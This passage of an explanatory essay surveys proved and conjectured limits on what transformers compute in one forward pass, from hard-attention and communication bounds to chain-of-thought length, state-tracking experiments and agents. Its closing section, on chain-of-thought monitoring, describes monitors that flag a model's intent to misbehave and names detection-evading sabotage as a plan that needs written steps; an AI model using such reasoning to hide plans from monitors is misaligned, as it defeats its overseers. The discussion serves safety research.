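Ten years before the refutation, Moshe Vardi, then the editor of *Communications of the ACM*, warned about the field's reliance on unproved assumptions. Fortnow replied on the blog he shares with Gasarch that researchers have to rely on assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds. He argued that even the riskier assumptions, such as the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, were unlikely to be disproved soon, so problems that depended on them were extremely hard in practice.

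Fortnow gave two examples of problems whose hardness rested on a conjecture, and one of them no longer needs it. The first was computing edit distance in fewer than about n² steps, which is thought to be impossible because of the strong hypothesis. The second was finding a vertex cover that is always less than, say, 1.99 times as large as necessary. Its hardness rested on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved, as Fortnow reported on 7 October 2026. The problem is therefore now known to be NP-hard, so its hardness requires only P ≠ NP.

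The defence works reasonably well for researchers choosing what to work on. For a decade, anyone who tried to compute edit distances much faster knew that success would refute the strong hypothesis, which was useful to know whether or not the hypothesis was true. But the defence is a weaker reason to call something impossible. The forecast that disproofs were unlikely soon was about what people could do, and AI systems changed that.

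Fortnow and Vardi did not disagree on this. By Fortnow's account, Vardi mainly objected to press reports that overstated how definite results were, including reports that nobody could improve the algorithm for edit distance. The same objection applies to the phrase "provably incapable". In the comments under Fortnow's post, Williams added that people outside science found the connections between problems more interesting than the fastest running times. The connections established by a conditional result still hold if its premise turns out to be false.

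### Four ways the question could be settled

A proof or refutation of the conjecture would decide whether the AI claims for P-complete tasks are true as theorems. Whether it affected anyone's expectations of a real model would depend on the sizes of the circuits involved. To compare the possibilities, take the circuit value problem with an input of 10,000 bits, one per token. A model with a trillion parameters performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^16 in total, and each operation takes many gates. The formulas in the table are invented examples, with all hidden constants set to 1:

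| Outcome | Example of a circuit size | Gates for 10,000 bits | Are the AI claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved, with a barely superpolynomial bound | At least 2^((log n)^(4/3)) | 3 billion | Yes |
| Proved, with an exponential bound | At least 2^(√n) | 10^30 | Yes |
| Refuted, with an enormous polynomial | At most n^100 | 10^400 | Not for padded models |
| Refuted, with a small polynomial | At most n² | 100 million | Not for padded models |

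In the first case, the claims become unconditional theorems, but the bound doesn't limit a model that already uses more than 10^16 gates. The size in this example grows like Anthropic's bound for the permanent, so a first proof might well give a bound like this one.

An exponential bound could rule out a real model if it does not weaken too quickly with depth. Håstad's bound for parity weakens quickly, since a circuit of depth d needs about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates for n input bits. The circuit described earlier for an 80-layer transformer has depth 1,523. At that depth, a bound of this form requires only about two gates for 10,000 bits.

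Any lower bound for state tracking must weaken in some such way as depth increases, because circuits can multiply permutations in pairs. Multiplying a list of about a million permutations this way takes 20 rounds. Each product needs a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows, so about 15 billion AND gates and a depth of 60 are enough for the whole list. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 therefore could not show that a model with enough layers and width fails on lists of this length. Nobody knows of a comparable method for the circuit value problem, so an exponential bound at every constant depth remains possible for that problem.

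If circuits with n^100 gates refuted the conjecture, the claims would be false for padded transformers, but no computer could run those circuits. The claims might still be true for models without padding. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was similarly impractical at first. According to Szeider, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, although every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis lost its premise.

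A refutation would matter most if the polynomial bounding the circuits' size were small. If threshold circuits of depth 12 and size n² could evaluate any circuit, a single forward pass might have room for work that now seems to require a long chain of written steps. Even then, we might not know how to construct those threshold circuits, and training would still have to find weights that imitate them. If the refutation included an efficient construction, engineers could set such weights by hand.

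## Which limits on transformers are proved without it?

Researchers have proved several limits on transformers without assuming this conjecture or a similar one. Each proof applies only to a restricted kind of model, either one that cannot average over many positions, one that is very narrow compared with the length of its input, or one that does too little computation in total. Polynomial-size threshold circuits have none of these restrictions, so none of the proofs settles the conjecture.

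### Models that cannot count

A transformer with unique hard attention can only compute functions in AC0, so it cannot compute parity. Each head in such a transformer copies information only from the position with the highest score, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0 and 0.

Hahn proved the limit for parity directly in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), with an argument similar to the one for AC0 circuits. Layer by layer, the proof fixes some input symbols so that they attract the heads' attention, until the output depends on only a constant number of the symbols still free. Flipping any other free symbol then changes the parity but not the output.

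Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) then showed in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that AC0 contains every language that unique hard attention transformers can recognise. The circuit that simulates a softmax transformer needs threshold gates to add up n numbers. Unique hard attention needs no such sum because it selects a single position, the one with the highest score. A circuit can find that score by comparing all pairs of scores at once. Each comparison involves only O(log n) bits, so a lookup table built from AND and OR gates can perform it.

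The limit no longer holds if a head can average over positions. A head that attends equally to every position of a bit string computes the fraction of ones. Checking whether this fraction is above one half gives the majority function, which is outside AC0. This is why averaging-hard attention can recognise majority, as Hao and colleagues proved.

Constant precision also prevents attention heads from averaging over long inputs. To attend equally to 1,000 positions, a head needs weights of 0.001. The smallest positive fixed-point number with eight bits after the point is 1/256, or about 0.004, so these weights round to zero. This helps explain why Li and colleagues could place constant-precision transformers in AC0. Svete and colleagues showed that these transformers remain in AC0 even with blank tokens added.

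Neither restriction describes deployed models well. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax is the only standard kind of attention in wide use, and *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) calls hard attention a strong assumption that may not hold in practice. Hard attention does have some support, because researchers who examine trained models often find heads that focus on just a few positions.

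The theorem's assumption of constant precision is harder to judge, because real models do use a fixed number of bits. But a 32-bit floating-point number can easily represent a weight of one millionth, so at the lengths current models accept, their precision is more like log precision than constant precision.

Softmax transformers with two layers can in theory compute parity, but trained ones do badly at it on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin argue that parity is hard to learn because every input bit affects the answer, so a model that computes it stops working if its weights change slightly. Deployed models do badly at parity, as the AC0 theorem predicts, but probably because it is hard to learn rather than impossible for them to compute.

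### Composing two functions in one layer

A different method proves limits on softmax transformers themselves by counting how much information attention can move. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that gives the mother of each of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then the profession of each mother ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single layer has to produce the answer at the position of the word "John" in the question. Attention from that position can select sentences about John, but not sentences about Helen, because the model has not yet computed that Helen is John's mother.

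The proof turns this into a problem for three people. Faye knows all the professions, Grace knows all the mothers, and Xavier knows whom the question is about. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can send "Helen". Faye doesn't know which name Xavier will need, so her message has to describe her whole table of professions. If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible tables, and she needs n log n bits. With fewer bits, two different tables produce the same message, and Xavier answers wrongly for one of them if the question concerns an entry where they differ.

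If a single transformer layer could compose the two functions, Faye would only need to send a short message. The output of an attention head is a weighted average, which is one sum over all tokens divided by another. Faye can add up the part of each sum that comes from her own tokens and send only the totals. If the layer has H heads that each output d numbers of p bits, the totals take H(d + 1)p bits. So a single layer cannot compose the two functions when H(d + 1)p is less than n log n.

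For a layer with 96 heads that each output 128 numbers of 16 bits, Faye's message has 198,144 bits, and the theorem applies once there are more than about 14,350 people. With 20,000 people and random tables, the layer gives a wrong answer at least 10 per cent of the time.

A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can look up Helen and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work for models with several layers, and their results for deeper models assume that L and NL differ.

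Other one-layer results vary the task or the model. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a single layer needs a width proportional to the number of links in a network just to find which point a given point links to. In *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, Kozachinskiy (2024) found tasks that remain hard for one layer even with unlimited precision, although the communication argument seems to depend on limited precision, because a number with unlimited precision could carry Faye's whole table.

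### L layers against L + 1

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives the first lower bound of this kind for transformers with several layers. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the type used in current language models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The task is a chain of lookups in L tables. The prompt lists the tables from largest to smallest, followed by a starting value and a query. Suppose there are two tables, the starting value is 3, and the query is 2. If entry 3 of the small table is 5, the model has to output entry (2, 5) of the large table. In general, each result and one part of the query together determine which entry to look up in the next larger table.

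On prompts of n tokens, a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot solve this task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H, d and p are again the number of heads, the numbers per head and the bits per number. The product Hdp is the model's width. With one more layer the task becomes easy, because each layer can do one lookup with a single head, and the width needs to grow only like a power of log n. Removing that layer raises the required width from a power of log n to a power of n.

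In the proof, each of L + 2 players holds one part of the prompt, and each layer becomes a round of communication. In every round, a player shows everything it knows to the players who hold earlier parts, and they reply. The reply is limited to about 2Hdp bits for each token that the asking player holds, so a player with a small table can't receive a large table in full. The players who reply then forget what they saw, because in a decoder no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones.

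Chen and colleagues then show, round by round, that the messages leave many possibilities open. For example, after three rounds, many third tables are still consistent with everything that the players after that table's holder have received. What those players show to the holders of larger tables in round four is therefore the same for all of these third tables, and so are the replies. Chen and colleagues can therefore choose replies that reveal little about the larger tables without considering each third table separately. After L rounds, two versions of the largest table still lead to identical messages but differ in an entry that the query can reach. The last player gives the same answer for both versions, so the answer is wrong for one of them.

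The theorem also shows, without any assumption, that writing down intermediate results helps. A narrow one-layer transformer can solve the task with a chain of thought of about L tokens, one per lookup. An encoder, which is a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions, needs at most about 2 log L + 1 layers, because every table entry can attend to later ones at the same time and each further layer doubles the distance covered. For 64 tables, that is 13 layers instead of 65.

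Later papers have reused the method. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation and compresses the earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. Even 2^(3L²) linear layers after each ordinary one (4,096 for L = 2) cannot make up for one missing layer of ordinary attention. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same communication model to find tasks that quantum circuits can do and narrow decoders cannot.

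### Why these bounds do not prove the conjecture

The theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu allows L to grow slowly with n, up to roughly log log n. One version of the task therefore cannot be solved by any decoder-only transformer with log precision and fixed numbers of layers, heads and dimensions. This does not prove the conjecture, because the proof works only while the width is a tiny power of the input length. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. If each layer has the 96 heads of the earlier example, the bound applies only to prompts of more than about 2^4,500 tokens. A TC0 circuit may have any polynomial size, so it can carry whole tables from one layer to the next. For any fixed number of tables, the task is in TC0.

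The proof depends just as much on the order of the tokens, because it relies on earlier players forgetting what later players showed them. But the gates of a circuit can read the input bits in any order. Encoders aren't restricted to one order either, and proving a similar bound for them would solve an open problem about circuits.

Chen and colleagues show this by simulating symmetric circuits, whose gates may compute any function of the number of ones among their inputs. An encoder whose weights may differ from position to position can simulate a symmetric circuit of depth L with s wires, using 6L layers and a width of about (s/n)². If someone proved that 18-layer encoders need a width of n^ε to solve some problem, for some ε > 0, it would follow that symmetric circuits of depth three need about n^(1+ε/2) wires to solve it. Nobody has found a useful lower bound for these circuits, even when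 the number of wires is only proportional to n.

The known lower bound on wires in threshold circuits does not help prove limits on encoders. For parity, the bound is barely above n at large depths. Simulating a single attention layer takes at least about n² wires, so a circuit that simulates an encoder already has far more wires than the bound requires.

### Problems that take too long

The earlier time hierarchy argument uses only the running time of a forward pass, which is about n² steps for a model of fixed size because it compares all pairs of tokens. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that no method is much faster than computing every attention head separately. That result depends on an unproved hypothesis, but the time hierarchy argument requires only that about n² steps are enough.

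One can then construct a problem that no such transformer solves:

1. Write every transformer as a string that lists its weights.
2. Let the input be one of these strings followed by any number of blanks. The correct answer is the opposite of what the described transformer outputs on that same input.
3. A program can find the answer by simulating the transformer. It stops after n³ steps, and if the simulation hasn't finished by then, the correct answer is defined to be 0. With enough blanks, n³ steps are always enough, because the simulation takes only about n² steps times a factor that depends on the transformer.
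4. If some transformer solved this problem, it would have to output the opposite of its own output when given its own description and enough blanks.

The problem is in P, and the argument is the proof of the time hierarchy theorem applied to transformers. No fixed transformer of any depth can solve the problem, but it was constructed only for this argument. Applying the argument to a natural task would require a proof that every algorithm for the task takes more than about n² steps. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) describes time bounds above n for specific problems as "virtually nonexistent".

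The argument also limits only the total amount of work, so adding blank tokens weakens it. With n² blank tokens, a forward pass does about n⁴ steps of work, and showing that the model fails then requires a harder problem, one that takes n⁵ steps.

A version of the theorem allows the weights to change with the input length, as long as they total fewer than about n bits. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues call such a bound "uninteresting" because it shows only that the model is too small to store a different solution for each length.

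### What follows for real models?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw practical conclusions from the time hierarchy. They ran the small language model Llama-3.2-3B and found that it performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, whatever the task. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate", and that agents cannot reliably check one another's work on such tasks.

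The time hierarchy theorem does not support these conclusions for their own examples. One example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the school method. The prompt contains 2n² numbers. For n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while a prompt with 20,000 numbers gives the model about 400 million pairs of tokens to compare. By this measure, the model does more than enough work, and faster methods of multiplying matrices widen the gap.

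Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 possible routes, but a textbook method that stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities takes about 400 million steps, less than one per cent of the operations their small model performs on 17 tokens. For large numbers of cities the task probably does take exponential time, but nobody has proved it. The model may still be unable to multiply the matrices or check the route, but not because either task takes too many operations.

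The theorem also covers only one forward pass, and a response usually takes many. Writing out the product of two 100 × 100 matrices takes at least 10,000 tokens, and the model runs a new pass for each. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each step is still a forward pass of the same complexity and the token budget is too small for many tasks. The first reason conflicts with the theorem that a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can carry out any polynomial-time computation. The second is correct for a fixed budget, but it applies equally to any computer that must stop after a fixed number of steps.

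A check can also take less computation than the task. To test whether an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B, an agent can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. The chance that it passes twenty such tests is below one in a million. An agent that can run ordinary programs could leave all the arithmetic to them, and Sikka and Sikka mention combined systems as a way around the limits.

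Their argument shows only that a prompt can always require more computation than the response allows, which is little help in deciding which tasks to keep away from a language model.

### How long must a chain of thought be?

Some lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought have also been proved without the conjecture. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that a model with unique hard attention needs a chain of at least about n tokens to compute the parity of n bits. Finding the median of n numbers or the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers also takes about n tokens. Deciding whether one point of a network leads to another takes a chain about as long as the written list of links.

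The proof extends Hahn's. Fixing part of the input makes each value the model computes depend on only a few of the symbols that are still free. Fixing one token of the chain then requires fixing only a constant number of further input symbols. Suppose 500,000 bits are still free and each token requires fixing at most 100 of them. Fixing a chain of 1,000 tokens then takes at most 100,000 bits, so the chain and the answer are settled while at least 400,000 bits are still free. This is impossible if the model computes parity, because flipping any one of the free bits changes the correct answer.

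These bounds are close to the best possible. For parity, the model can write down the running parity after each bit. For multiplication, a method based on the Fourier transform needs about n log n tokens, while long multiplication needs about n². No polynomial number of tokens is enough for parity if all the tokens in the chain are blank.

In experiments by Amiri and colleagues, small transformers trained to compute the parity of up to 500 bits still succeeded when the chain of thought contained only about every third running parity, but failed when it was much shorter. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem does not apply to the softmax attention of ordinary transformers. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a softmax model could learn to solve any of these tasks with a much shorter chain.

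Tomlinson and colleagues use a different model, in which, wherever the text is cut in two, the first part can influence the next token only through a constant number of bits summarising it and a constant number of its tokens. They prove that majority requires a chain of about n tokens in this model, as does deciding whether some pair of numbers in a list of n numbers adds up to zero with the last number, modulo n². Parity needs no chain, because a single bit can summarise the parity of the first part. Majority requires a count, which takes about log n bits.

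The required length therefore depends heavily on the assumptions about attention:

| Model | Chain needed for parity | Chain needed for majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | At least about n tokens | At least about n tokens |
| Constant information flow (Tomlinson and colleagues) | None | At least about n tokens |
| Softmax attention with log precision | None | None |

The bound for majority in the first row follows from the general theorem of Amiri and colleagues, because majority is still undecided when most of the bits are free.

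When Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on majority, number matching and network connectivity, its chains of thought grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance dropped when the token budget was small. Both the growth and the drop fit the theory, but a softmax model can in principle compute majority without any chain of thought, so the results probably reflect training more than the limits of the architecture.

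Both sets of bounds concern the worst case, so a model with a shorter chain might fail on only a few inputs. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) study average accuracy in *Ceiling of a Task*. They prove that if a model's chain is replaced with text that does not depend on it, such as blank tokens, the model can do no better than the best constant-depth circuits. This theorem needs no assumption, but it is useful only when we know how well such circuits can do. For multiplying permutations, if the model has log precision, the claim that the circuits can only guess requires TC0 ≠ NC1. With constant precision, the circuits are in AC0 and the proved bounds apply.

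The time hierarchy theorem also gives lower bounds on chain length for softmax models. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) steps, the chain must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens, because each token takes about n² steps to compute. Some problems in P therefore need chains of n^10 tokens or more. The only known examples are artificial, as they are for a single forward pass.

### The barrier

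Merrill and Sabharwal showed that padded transformers solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. An unconditional proof that these models cannot solve some problem in P, however artificial, would therefore prove that P is not contained in uniform TC0, a conjecture that has been open for decades.

Switching to softmax attention or changing the width does not remove the barrier, because the extension by Svete and colleagues also covers those models. Reducing the precision to a constant removes it, but only because the model can then compute only functions in AC0.

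Blank tokens also show why the other proofs do not extend to all of TC0. In the communication argument, the player at the end of the prompt receives little information because it holds few tokens. If that player also held as many blank tokens as the largest table has entries, the player with that table could send all of it. The time hierarchy argument works for any fixed amount of padding, such as n² or n^100 tokens, but each amount requires a different hard problem. Proving the uniform conjecture would require a single problem in P that transformers cannot solve with any polynomial amount of padding.

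## Would a proof tell us what a real model cannot do?

A proof of the conjecture would tell us very little about any particular model. It would guarantee errors on P-complete tasks at infinitely many input lengths, but perhaps on only one input at each length. A deployed model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, and all of these errors could occur on longer inputs.

What a model can do in one pass depends less on whether the conjecture is true than on how many layers the model has, whether the task has a shortcut that needs only a few layers, and whether training finds that shortcut. Trained models often fail at tasks that threshold circuits can solve at every length, and they solve many realistic cases of tasks that such circuits probably cannot solve in general.

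### How far a fixed number of layers goes

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can multiply permutation lists of every length in one pass. But a network that multiplies the permutations in pairs, as described earlier, needs only 20 rounds for a million of them.

Each round takes several layers. In 2023 Bingbin Liu and several colleagues described a network of this kind in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that the network lacked residual connections, the standard wiring that adds each layer's output to its input, and relied on an unusual way of encoding positions. Their own construction has residual connections and does not rely on that encoding. It needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for lists of up to n permutations. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

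| Layers | Complete rounds | Longest list the construction covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 4 |
| 32 | 6 | 64 |
| 80 | 18 | 262,144 |
| 85 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 152 | 36 | 69 billion |

The lengths quoted earlier, 107 for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80, are higher because Merrill and Sabharwal count fractions of a round there.

Lyu and colleagues point out that even ResNet-152, an image network with 152 layers, has constant depth in the theoretical sense, because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. But the table shows that this may matter little in practice, since a transformer with that many layers could multiply any list of permutations that fits into a present-day model's context.

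Context length can be a tighter limit than depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers to decide whether the links in a network of n points lead from one point to another. 80 layers are therefore enough for 2.1 billion points, a size they call practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, or about 10^28 for a network of that size. A model with room for a million tokens could handle at most 99 points this way, which would take only 32 layers.

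### When there is no known shortcut

Multiplying in pairs works because the combined effect of two permutations of five objects is again one of only 120 permutations. The same method works for repeating any step function with a small number of states. Suppose a prompt lists, for each of 1,000 states, the state that comes next. One round can simultaneously replace every entry with the entry it points to, which produces a table for two steps. The next rounds produce tables for four steps, then eight, and so on, so about 14 rounds cover 10,000 steps.

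Such a table is impossible if the state is large. For a 64-bit state, it would need 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, the state is the whole row of cells, so the table for 10,000 cells would need 2^10,000 entries.

A smaller shortcut still works for Rule 110, because a cell's value after k rounds depends only on the starting values of the 2k + 1 cells centered on it. A table with 2^21 rows, about two million, can therefore cover ten rounds at once. If every layer contained such a table, 100 layers could cover 1,000 rounds. Covering 10,000 rounds with 100 layers would require 2^201 rows in each table.

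Nobody knows how to predict 10,000 rounds of Rule 110 with a 100-layer network of feasible size, and it is probably impossible. A proof of the conjecture would not establish that, because the conjecture only rules out handling every length with circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. A small, shallow circuit for 10,000 rounds could still exist. The main reason to expect a real model to fail is that nobody has found a suitable shortcut, and this reason does not depend on a proof.

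### How many steps trained networks can follow

Researchers often test state tracking on three sets of 60 operations that differ in how hard it is to combine them:

- Z60 is addition modulo 60. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so counting how often each one occurs is enough.
- A4 × Z5 combines permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. The order matters, but TC0 circuits can still multiply lists of any length.
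- A5 contains the permutations of five objects that one can produce with an even number of swaps. Multiplying them is NC1-complete, as it is for all permutations of five objects.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, trained several kinds of network to output the running product after every element of a list. They recorded the fewest layers that gave more than 90 per cent accuracy at each list length. A recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function to its state after every token, needed only one layer for all three sets at every list length.

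Transformers needed more layers for longer lists from A5, and so did S4 and Mamba, two state-space models with a simpler state update. This fits the theory, but all three also needed more layers for longer lists from A4 × Z5, where a constant-depth circuit exists. On both sets, transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

Merrill and Sabharwal later measured the effect of depth on A5 more precisely. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations. For each depth, they found the last position in the list at which the best network was still at least 95 per cent accurate. If n is that position, the results roughly follow the line

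layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length therefore takes about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. On this line, 24 layers are enough for about 313 permutations, while the construction guarantees only 16. The comparison somewhat favours the trained networks, because they are allowed mistakes on 5 per cent of random lists, while the construction is correct on every list. If the trend continued, 80 layers would be enough for about a million permutations, but that is far outside the tested range.

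Making the networks wider helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added about seven permutations. At that rate, a six-layer network would need vectors with roughly 700 trillion entries to reach 313.

A 2026 study by He and colleagues found a similar effect of depth. Without a chain of thought, two-layer transformers could follow about 8 permutations from A5, four-layer ones about 30 and eight-layer ones about 110. Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives only about 31 for eight layers. The two experiments used different training and different measures of success, so neither set of numbers is a fixed property of the architecture.

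### What weights can express and what training finds

A proof about circuits concerns whether suitable weights exist. Training may never find them, even if they do.

He and colleagues show this with lists of 128 elements from A4 × Z5. Without a chain of thought, their four-layer transformers got exactly a quarter of the answers right. Counting how often each element occurs narrows the 60 possible products down to four, and the networks apparently learned to count and then guess among those four. A constant-depth circuit can find the exact product, but the transformers did not learn to do so. Another possible explanation for such failures, which Merrill and colleagues mention, is that fixed-depth transformers cannot express everything in TC0.

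Training can also miss an easy solution when the model is allowed to write intermediate steps. He and colleagues trained transformers to write down only some of the running products of permutations in A5, so each written step had to cover several permutations. Accuracy stayed at chance unless the model wrote one product for every permutation. Yet four-layer networks can follow about 30 permutations in a single pass, so skipping a few should have been possible.

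Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the task of finding the end of a chain. A one-layer transformer can solve this task if it writes down the points along the way. But if almost all training examples start far from the end, rewarding correct answers barely changes the model's behaviour, even after exponentially long training. The model at first moves along the chains at random, so it has little chance of following a long one correctly and being rewarded.

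A task can also be hard in general while its usual cases are easy. Merrill and colleagues prove that keeping track of a chessboard is NC1-complete if each move gives only its starting and target squares. In their proof, exchanging two pieces takes 12 moves, half of which move an opposing piece back and forth between two squares. A list of 1,000 exchanges becomes a game of 12,000 moves, and the proof requires dropping the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

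People don't normally play chess like this. In an ordinary game, most pieces move only a few times, so a model can usually identify the piece on a square by tracing it back through a few earlier moves. Standard chess notation may make this easier still, because it also names the type of piece that moves.

Random lists from A5 don't have such easy cases. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth can do little better than guess once the lists are long enough, so its successes on A5 are possible only because the lists are short.

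### Frontier models that have to answer immediately

Large language models usually reason in writing before they answer. To measure what they can do without written reasoning, researchers have to make them answer immediately.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested LLMs on questions that require several facts in sequence. One question was which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

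| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near the level of guessing. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning directly, so he counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong. He thought there was a small chance that hidden reasoning had inflated the scores.

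These limits change as models improve. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. One of Gao's test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

A lack of layers alone probably doesn't explain the failure at four facts. When Greenblatt put the lookup tables into the prompt and repeated the problem several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question with two or three lookups and more than 75 per cent of those with four. With the tables in the prompt, the model no longer has to recall the facts. The tables may also help because attention can read the prompt in any layer, whereas a fact stored in the weights may be available only in certain layers. If the model finds the first fact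 too late, the layers that contain the next one may already have run.

Whether a model can combine two facts can also depend on how it learned them, which makes no difference to the task's complexity. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had learned in ordinary training.

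Models' scores on arithmetic also do not follow the complexity classes. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that GPT-5.5, answering immediately, solved 99.8 per cent of problems with five to seven arithmetic operations and 98.5 per cent of multiplications of four-digit numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61.7 and 65.7 per cent. The way they had to prompt these two models may have skewed the scores. TC0 circuits can multiply numbers of any length, so the conjecture cannot explain why Opus 4.6 fails at about a third of these multiplications. Evaluating arithmetic expressions of any length is probably outside TC0, yet GPT-5.5 makes almost no mistakes on short ones.

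Blank tokens can raise a model's accuracy even though they add no serial steps. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numbers and add them. Fifty blank tokens between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of Kimi K2 from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent, and that of DeepSeek V3 from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. In Greenblatt's tests, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18 to 34 per cent. A shortage of layers therefore cannot have been the only limit on these models' accuracy.

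He and his colleagues interpret a similar test as support for their theory. They described A5 in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave an object's starting orientation, a list of rotations and a table showing how each rotation changes each orientation. Without written reasoning, no model named the right final orientation more than 3 per cent of the time, even after only four rotations. Guessing would be right 1.7 per cent of the time.

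The theory does not predict failure at this length. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 13 layers are enough to multiply four permutations, and a model with 32 billion parameters has far more. The Qwen3 models did just as badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, whose word problems are in TC0, so their scores would probably have been the same if TC0 contained all of P.

Written reasoning did not make the models reliable either. Qwen3-32B solved 62 per cent of the problems with four rotations and 29 per cent of those with eight. It could have solved all of them by looking up each orientation in turn and writing it down, so the theorem that a chain of thought is enough to solve any polynomial-time problem did not predict its performance.

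### Tools, code and agents

Once a model can run code, the limit on a single forward pass no longer applies to the whole system. To predict 10,000 rounds of Rule 110, the model only has to write a short loop, which an ordinary computer then runs. Together they can solve any problem in P, given enough time and memory. The model's layers then limit only how well it writes the program and uses the result.

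An agent, a model that repeatedly acts and reads the results, can also take far more serial steps than it has layers, because every action starts new forward passes with new input. If the agent can save notes in files, it can continue a computation that no longer fits in its context. The number of steps then depends mainly on how much time and money the user is willing to spend.

This can make a large difference to what the same model achieves. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 45.8 per cent of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems when it answered immediately. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimated that the same model, working as an agent, could complete half of the test tasks that take a person around five hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time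 horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

In practice, agents are often limited more by reliability than by depth. An agent that performs 1,000 steps itself, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, finishes without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. It can do better by checking its work, or by writing a program to repeat the step, which it has to get right only once. The limits from complexity theory that still apply to such an agent are the ones that apply to every computer, such as the time needed to solve problems that have no polynomial-time algorithm.

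## Does the conjecture support monitoring a model's written reasoning?

The conjecture supports one step of an argument for monitoring what language models write as they reason. If it is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do every polynomial-time task in a single forward pass, so some tasks require the model to write down intermediate results. The argument also assumes that making dangerous plans is one of those tasks and that people can understand what the model writes, neither of which follows from the conjecture.

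Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the argument. A monitor is an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave, so that developers can block or review its response. The reasons to expect such signs in the text are these:

1. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to an early layer only through a generated token.
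2. A computation with more serial steps than one forward pass allows must therefore go through the written text.
3. The most dangerous plans, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, need that many serial steps.
4. People or automated monitors can understand the text well enough to recognise such a plan.

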